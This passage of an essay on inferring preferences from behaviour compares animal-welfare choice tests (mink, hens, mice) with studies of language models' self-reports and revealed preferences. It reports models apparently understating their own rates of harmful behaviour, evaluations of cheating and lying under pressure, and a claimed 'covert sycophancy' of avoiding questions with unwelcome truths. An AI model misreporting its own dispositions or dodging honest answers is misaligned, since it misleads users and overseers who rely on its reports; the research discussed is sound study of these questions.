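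People can feign regret, just as a boy can tell his aunt that he loves the jumper she knitted and never wear it. The post suggests asking people when they think regret is likely to be genuine, or looking for bodily signs of it. An observer could also offer the boy a private exchange and see whether he keeps the jumper. Each check relies on a further assumption, namely that people judge regret well, that researchers have matched the bodily signs to real regret, or that the boy chooses what he wants when his aunt isn't looking. The checks are still useful because their results could easily have conflicted. If the boy's words, private choices and bodily signs all suggest the same preference, it is hard to believe that all three are misleading.

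Someone can sincerely regret a choice and still be wrong about the basis of their preference. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Similarly, someone who regrets buying a house may blame the kitchen when she is unhappy because the traffic keeps her awake.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem is not a problem if a preference is just a pattern in choices. On Thoma's view, Ruth prefers clove tea in all three rows of the first table because she would choose it in all three. The theorem is a problem for those who think that a preference underlies the choices, and for anyone who says that a person sometimes chooses what she does not prefer. A behaviourist avoids the ambiguity, but she can't describe the smoker as acting against his own preference unless some of his other choices show that preference.

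The theorem is also compatible with successful prediction. All the explanations of Ruth predict the same behaviour, and predictions about changed circumstances can also hold whichever explanation is true. If rain made the walk to the café worse by 5, the man who wants coffee and the man who enjoys the walk would both stay at home. Rawat and Rust note that whole classes of these predictions are robust, although others, like the one about the road works, depend on which rewards are true.

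We need an assumption beyond the behaviour itself mainly to judge what would be good for someone, or whether she has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. The sales figures are the same whether the adverts informed the customers or manipulated them, so someone has to decide which of their choices express what they want.

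*Normative assumptions: regret* goes further and treats such assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants. On this view they are neither true nor false, but can match our judgement more or less closely. That seems right for some of them. Whether the smoker's "real" preference is the one he has on a calm morning or at the tobacconist's may depend partly on what we choose to call real. But it is hard to believe that a woman who likes clove tea differs only by definition from one who loathes every cup she drinks.

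Some assumptions are better supported than others, even though behaviour alone can't decide between them. Introspection and Ruth's likeness to other people both support "Ruth usually goes for what she wants", while the only support for "Ruth always gets everything backwards" is that it fits her behaviour. The more detailed an assumption is, the more independent support it needs. We can conclude that Patient B preferred the sugar water by assuming little more than that he wasn't choosing the opposite of what he wanted. But if a man eats donuts twice a week, we need a theory of temptation, and a reason to think it applies to him, before we can conclude that he really prefers vegetables.

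## Animals and language models: agents without a usable report

A man who eats donuts twice a week can say what he would rather eat, and his answer is some evidence of his preferences, even if it is wrong. A hen cannot tell us what it prefers. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to act as an assistant. It can answer questions about its preferences, but its answers may not be about itself. With both hens and language models, an observer therefore has to rely mainly on behaviour.

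### Offering an animal two options

In the simplest choice test, researchers give an animal two options and record which one it goes to first, where it stays longer, or how much it eats or drinks. Pfefferle and colleagues tested people, mice and six macaques. They offered the macaques five different drinks, two bottles at a time, for 15 minutes. They repeated every pair with the bottles swapped, because a monkey that always drinks on the left would otherwise seem to prefer whatever is there.

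A choice test may also fail to reveal an animal's preference. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. When other researchers then offered these mice the same drinks in a T-maze, a corridor that splits into two branches, the mice went into both branches about equally often and hardly drank anything. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the mice didn't care which drink they got, as Patient B at first seemed not to.

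Researchers can test some preferences without apparatus, by watching where animals place themselves. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* (Dawkins, 2023) points out that very young broiler chickens choose to huddle together, while older ones space themselves out. But an animal may stand somewhere because it has nothing better to do. Dawkins therefore thinks that to show an animal values something, researchers must show that it will learn an arbitrary action to get it. Hens will peck a key to reach straw, and calves will push a panel with their heads to get a few minutes with a calf they know. Straw doesn't naturally lead a hen to peck a key, so instinct alone is a poor explanation.

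Such tests can also change what they measure. In one experiment, young cows learned to operate a panel with their noses to earn 15 minutes of lying down. To see whether a cow would do it again, the researchers had to make her stand up. Lying down may be less attractive to a cow who knows she will have to get up so soon.

### What mink will push for

A *consumer-demand test* measures how much an animal cares about something, which a choice between two options doesn't show. Researchers make the animal work harder and harder for access to a resource and record how its use of the resource changes.

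Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested eight male and eight female mink in this way. Each lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One gave access to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, and another was empty. The other five each held one of the following: a raised platform, a second nest, toys, a plastic tunnel, or objects such as traffic cones that changed every day. To enter a compartment, the mink had to push through a door that the researchers loaded with up to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for a week.

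Mason and colleagues calculated four measures of value. Two are simple: the heaviest door an animal would push, and the total weight it pushed over the experiment. *Consumer surplus* is the area under a graph of use against price. *Elasticity* describes how quickly use falls as the price rises. With two prices, it is

elasticity = log(visits at the higher price / visits at the lower price) / log(higher price / lower price)

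Suppose a mink visits three compartments 40 times each when the doors weigh 0.25 kilograms. The differences appear only when the doors weigh 1 kilogram:

| | Visits at 0.25 kg | Visits at 1 kg | Elasticity | Total weight pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 40 | 36 | −0.08 | Rises from 10 to 36 kg |
| Pool | 40 | 20 | −0.5 | Rises from 10 to 20 kg |
| Toys | 40 | 5 | −1.5 | Falls from 10 to 5 kg |

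*Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* explains that use of necessities hardly falls as price rises, while use of luxuries falls quickly. In the mink experiment, the pool came first on all four measures, though its lead was not enormous on at least one of them. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total for the pool than for the next most popular compartment.

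The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of the pool for a day and measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the mink went without food, and didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, says the rises for food and the pool were not significantly different, but the test value it gives (t = 2.47 for 14 animals) would normally indicate a significant difference. Either the number is a misprint or losing the pool was less stressful than hunger. Mink whose cortisol rose more after losing the pool also became more active, so some of the rise may reflect exertion.

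The empty compartment and the changing objects make it unlikely that the mink wanted only more space or something new. Swimming may not have been the basis of the preference, since a mink can also drink from a pool, wade in it or look for prey. These mink had grown up in farm conditions and came from more than seventy generations of captive animals, so they are unlikely to have learned to like water when they were young. The attraction was probably inherited, although each mink presumably had to try the pool before it knew what the door led to.

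### Familiarity, time and missing options

An animal may avoid or approach something just because it is unfamiliar. Pfefferle and colleagues therefore let their mice drink each liquid for a day before the test. *Habituation with apparatus and group testing improves assessment of fish preferences* makes a similar case for letting fish get used to the test tank. But no amount of familiarity is neutral, because repeated exposure can create a liking, as Zajonc found with his octagons.

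A choice can also reflect only what the animal wants at that moment. *A history-based method to estimate animal preference* objects that many studies treat a single choice as a preference, although an animal may choose differently on later days. The paper weights and adds up the results of successive tests, and finds that some fish have one preferred item and others have several. The mink had a week at each level of effort, which partly answers this objection. Even a consistent choice may be bad for the animal in the long run if the harm comes too late for the animal to connect it with the choice.

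The hardest objection to answer is that animals can choose only from what researchers offer them. The mink may have preferred the pool only because nobody offered them live fish. These mink had also used a pool for weeks before they lost it, and a farm mink that has never seen one may not miss it. Mason and colleagues think that caging frustrates mink by preventing them from swimming, but the cortisol results are better evidence of the effect of losing a pool than of never having had one. Other studies of whether farmed mink need swimming water have been inconclusive.

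Even the effort an animal makes is an uncertain measure of how much it wants something. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* notes that animals with little else to do may find pressing a lever rewarding in itself. A mink may similarly enjoy pushing doors. Comparing compartments behind equally heavy doors reduces this problem, because any pleasure in pushing should apply to all of them. Researchers also often use food as a standard of comparison. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* compares how heavy a door turkeys will push for a particular floor covering and for feed.

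### What models report about themselves

Researchers can ask a language model to report what it would do before they test it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such reports with behaviour on nine sets of tests, using twelve model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were three more capable models, each run with and without written reasoning before answering.

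In one evaluation, researchers asked a model factual questions on many subjects and measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. A model might do so in 10 per cent of cases for astronomy, for example, and 40 per cent for law. The researchers also asked the model to predict its rate for each subject, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Other evaluations covered behaviours such as discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure.

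| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's prediction, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
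| The model's report about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same items | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

When the models had only a description, their reports were almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but the models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The reports fail Nisbett and Wilson's test because they were no better than an outsider's.

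The figure of 0.35 exaggerates the advantage of other models, because it comes from an average of many answers, and averaging removes noise. A fairer comparison is between single models. Each model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so they were barely more informative about that model than about the others.

The models might have had little to know about themselves if they had all behaved alike. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

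1 − (*r* / *c*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.8)<sup>2</sup>, or 44 per cent. The estimates ranged from about 4 per cent for answering factual questions correctly to about 97 per cent for following rules during tasks that involve tools, so some evaluations left plenty of room for self-knowledge.

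However, a low correlation may reflect misreporting instead of ignorance. Some models answered that they would never give way to a user or do anything harmful, whatever the situation. These answers score zero because they don't distinguish between situations, but they could be denials instead of honest mistakes. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of getting franker answers, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from misreporting.

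In the study of rental homes, people described their own choices more accurately than paid observers did. The language models, however, predicted their own behaviour less accurately than a different model given the same record. The tasks were not equivalent, since the people could remember their choices, while the models had to forecast behaviour they had no memory of. Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models' predictions improved in the situations covered by the training, but the training also changed their behaviour, so each model partly described how it had behaved before.

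*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between models' self-ratings and the advice they give. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios on which people disagreed. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because half of a particular set of scenarios is not the same standard as the middle of a questionnaire scale. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice, which is stronger evidence of a gap.

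### Ratings that do predict choices

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of some 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, they offered each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to choose one task from each pair and do it. A model was more likely to choose the task it had rated higher. When it chose the same task both times a pair came up, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

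The ratings were also fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two requests for the same rating. But their influence on choice was modest in the model where the link was weakest, with a reported coefficient of just over 0.016. If this is the effect of one rating point in a logit rule, that model would choose a task rated 50 points higher about 69 per cent of the time.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Nahum and colleagues used tasks as different as planning a holiday and counting from 1 to a billion, and the type of task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in ratings. An outsider could have guessed many of these ratings. When the researchers asked people how motivated a typical human would be to do 60 of the tasks, the answers correlated at 0.47 with the models' ratings. A model that has learned only which tasks people find dull could rate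 counting low and then avoid it, without any information specific to itself.

Nahum and colleagues did not test this possibility by checking whether one model's ratings predict another's choices. If other models' ratings predicted a model's choices just as well as its own, the results would agree completely with those of Blandfort and Pawar. If the model's own ratings predicted them better, the model would have some knowledge of its own preferences, at least for choosing tasks. Until someone makes this comparison, the study is good evidence that a model's ratings help to predict its choices, but weak evidence of introspection.

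The form of the question may also matter. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when models compared two situations instead of estimating a rate for each. Many models that denied any bad behaviour when asked about one situation could identify which of two situations was more likely to produce it. B also revealed more when he had two drinks to compare.

### Choosing a task and having to start it

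Nahum and colleagues recorded each choice and stopped the model before it could do the task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead had 20 models write their choice on the first line and then begin the work. They argue that this reveals preferences better than a hypothetical question, because the model has to do the task it chose. This is a good argument for people, since a dull task takes them time and effort. It applies to a model only if doing more of a task matters to the model in some way, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test. The design does at least ensure that the choice leads to the work.

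In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals, and the creative ones were inventing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never did, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

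The models may be avoiding the risk of errors rather than tedium. All three tedious tasks have correct answers, and none of the creative ones does. A longer list of Roman numerals, unlike a longer list of metaphors, therefore offers more chances to make a mistake, and a model avoiding errors would behave much like one avoiding tedium. The more capable models showed the stronger effect even though they should make fewer errors, which is some evidence against this explanation. Offering dull tasks with no correct answer, such as describing 80 nearly identical grey squares, could separate the two explanations.

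In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The models labelled each question for 15 features, including what Wang and colleagues call *uncomfortable truth*, which is whether the person asking would find an honest answer unwelcome. A high level of uncomfortable truth lowered a question's score by 310 points, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. A model would therefore choose such a question about 14 per cent of the time over an otherwise identical question with the baseline level of uncomfortable truth.

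Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, meaning that models avoid saying anything when honesty would be unwelcome. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model could always answer another question. A user with an awkward question normally asks only that one, and the model may then answer it honestly. The labels are also uncertain, because the models often disagreed about which questions had the feature. There is better evidence that models avoid such questions when they have an alternative than there is for this explanation of why they do.

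The experiments did not measure feelings, although words such as "tedium" suggest boredom, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have feelings. Someone who thinks that mink suffer without a pool can cite their cortisol levels and a nervous system much like ours, but a model has neither. Its training data also includes many complaints about boring work, so it could learn to avoid such work whether or not it feels anything.

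### Correcting for position

Like a monkey that always drinks on the left, some models favour an option because of where it comes. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and added a term for position, α, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(taking the first option) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub> + α)/400</sup>)

The scores s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly the model favours each option. If they are equal, any departure from a 50 per cent chance of taking the first option comes from position. The table gives this chance for five of the models, in choices between questions and between work tasks from various occupations.

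| | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 52% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

An observer who always listed the same work task first would learn almost nothing about Llama 3.3's preferences. Random order and the extra term correct for most of the bias toward the first option if that bias is about equally strong in every pair. But when a model nearly always takes the first option, its estimated preferences depend on the few times it chose the second.

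Wang and colleagues didn't apply the correction when they counted cycles. They found that more capable models produced fewer cycles, but a strong position bias can create cycles by itself. When they left out the models with the strongest biases, the evidence for this trend became weaker for questions and disappeared for work tasks. They argue correctly that the models' choices are incoherent whatever the cause, but a habit of taking the first option is not evidence of a circular preference between the tasks.

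### Coherent choices and several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for cycles in models' choices that the position of the options could not explain. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill, varying the wording and the order of the options. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

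The researchers tested whether a single ranking with random noise could produce such results. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain. But the rule is strict, and a single ranking can break it if some pairs are easier to compare than others. Differences in difficulty can't explain a true cycle, like the one about the athlete, in which the model's usual choices form a loop.

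Chawla and colleagues therefore assumed that a model has up to five rankings and uses one of them each time it chooses:

P(i over j) = Σ π<sub>k</sub> × [α<sub>k</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>k</sub>) × L(θ<sub>ik</sub> − θ<sub>jk</sub>)]

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the chance of using ranking k, α<sub>k</sub> is the chance of then picking at random, and L is the logit rule applied to the difference between the two options' scores. The model describes choices like those of the guest whose ranking of drinks depended on her mood. On pairs the researchers had left out, it predicted choices as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest improvements on the moral choices and the half-lives.

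To count the rankings, they used a measure that gives less weight to rarely used ones:

effective number = e<sup>−Σ π<sub>k</sub> log π<sub>k</sub></sup>

Human answers to the moral questions, pooled from many people, fitted three rankings with shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, or an effective number of about 2.6 rankings. The most common ranking favoured children and pregnant women, and the second favoured people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's answers fitted only one ranking, which was much like the most common human one. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers had an effective number of nearly five, although the method was less reliable at recovering five rankings in tests with invented data.

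These rankings need not be separate sets of values. Some models also had several rankings of cities by population, which have only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, presumably because of errors about Denver's population rather than competing preferences. Chawla and colleagues also distinguish between having several rankings and having several sets of values, and add that nobody has yet checked the rankings against what happens inside the models. For moral choices, too, better prediction shows that several rankings are a useful description, but not that a model contains them.

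Choices about money were more orderly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of investments described by their expected return (μ) and risk (σ, the standard deviation). They estimated how each model traded one against the other, using

V = μ − β(σ<sup>2</sup> + μ<sup>2</sup>)

A larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. It was positive for every model and ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8 per cent and a risk of 10, and another has a return of 12 per cent and a risk of 30. With the lower β, the investments are worth about 7.5 and 8.8, so the riskier one is better. With the higher β, they are worth about 6.1 and 0.1, so the safer one is much better.

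None of the models preferred an investment that was worse in both respects, and cycles were rare. But several models almost always favoured one position when the two investments were identical. For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores that determine the next word and measure this bias exactly. Suppose a model favours the first option by 3 when X comes first and by 1 when Y does. Half the difference, (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, is its preference for X, and the average, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, is its position bias. Researchers can use these scores to measure a disposition without hundreds of repeated choices, but the scores don't explain why the model has it.

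Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models favoured one over the other, although a sensible chooser should ignore such an option. The models usually kept the same favourite, so the extra option mattered mainly when the first two were nearly equal.

Buchanan and Foster found few cycles, while Chawla and colleagues found many. They mostly tested different models, but the options they offered probably matter too. Two investments can be compared using the same pair of numbers, whereas the differences between an athlete and an old woman are harder to put on one scale. Anyone asking whether a model's preferences are coherent therefore has to say which preferences they mean.

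### Whether training explains the preferences

Wang and colleagues also claim that the aims of training do not easily explain many of the preferences they found, which they call *emergent*. The models avoided tedious work, although companies want them to do it and often reward them for doing it. They preferred questions that invited abstract reflection, like that in the essays they wrote when free to choose a topic, to nearly every kind of question that people had asked. They also preferred scientific and technical work to real estate tasks, although nobody seems to have trained them to dislike real estate.

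These are reasons to think that nobody intended the preferences, but not that something other than training produced them. A dentist who uses clove oil may cause his patients to hate cloves without intending to. A company that rewards correct answers might likewise teach a model to avoid long lists in which it could make mistakes. Or a model might learn its aversion earlier, from text in which people complain about sorting things and enjoy making up jokes.

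Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their models with *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Without that comparison, they can't tell which stage of training produced a preference. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of the ten kinds of question correlated at 0.79, which suggests a shared source. But the companies train their models on similar texts and with similar methods, so the correlation doesn't show which of these is responsible.

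Training can create a preference. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one cautious, and its choices closely matched the targets. As with the rats and the smell of cloves, this does not show how other models acquired their attitudes.

The source of a model's preference may nevertheless be easier to find than the source of a man's dislike of cloves. Developers can keep copies of a model from different stages of its training and give each copy the same choices. If the base model didn't favour shorter tedious tasks and a later copy did, they would know the preference appeared between the two. They could then repeat the training from the earlier copy without the rewards they suspected. The man's childhood can't be repeated with a different dentist.
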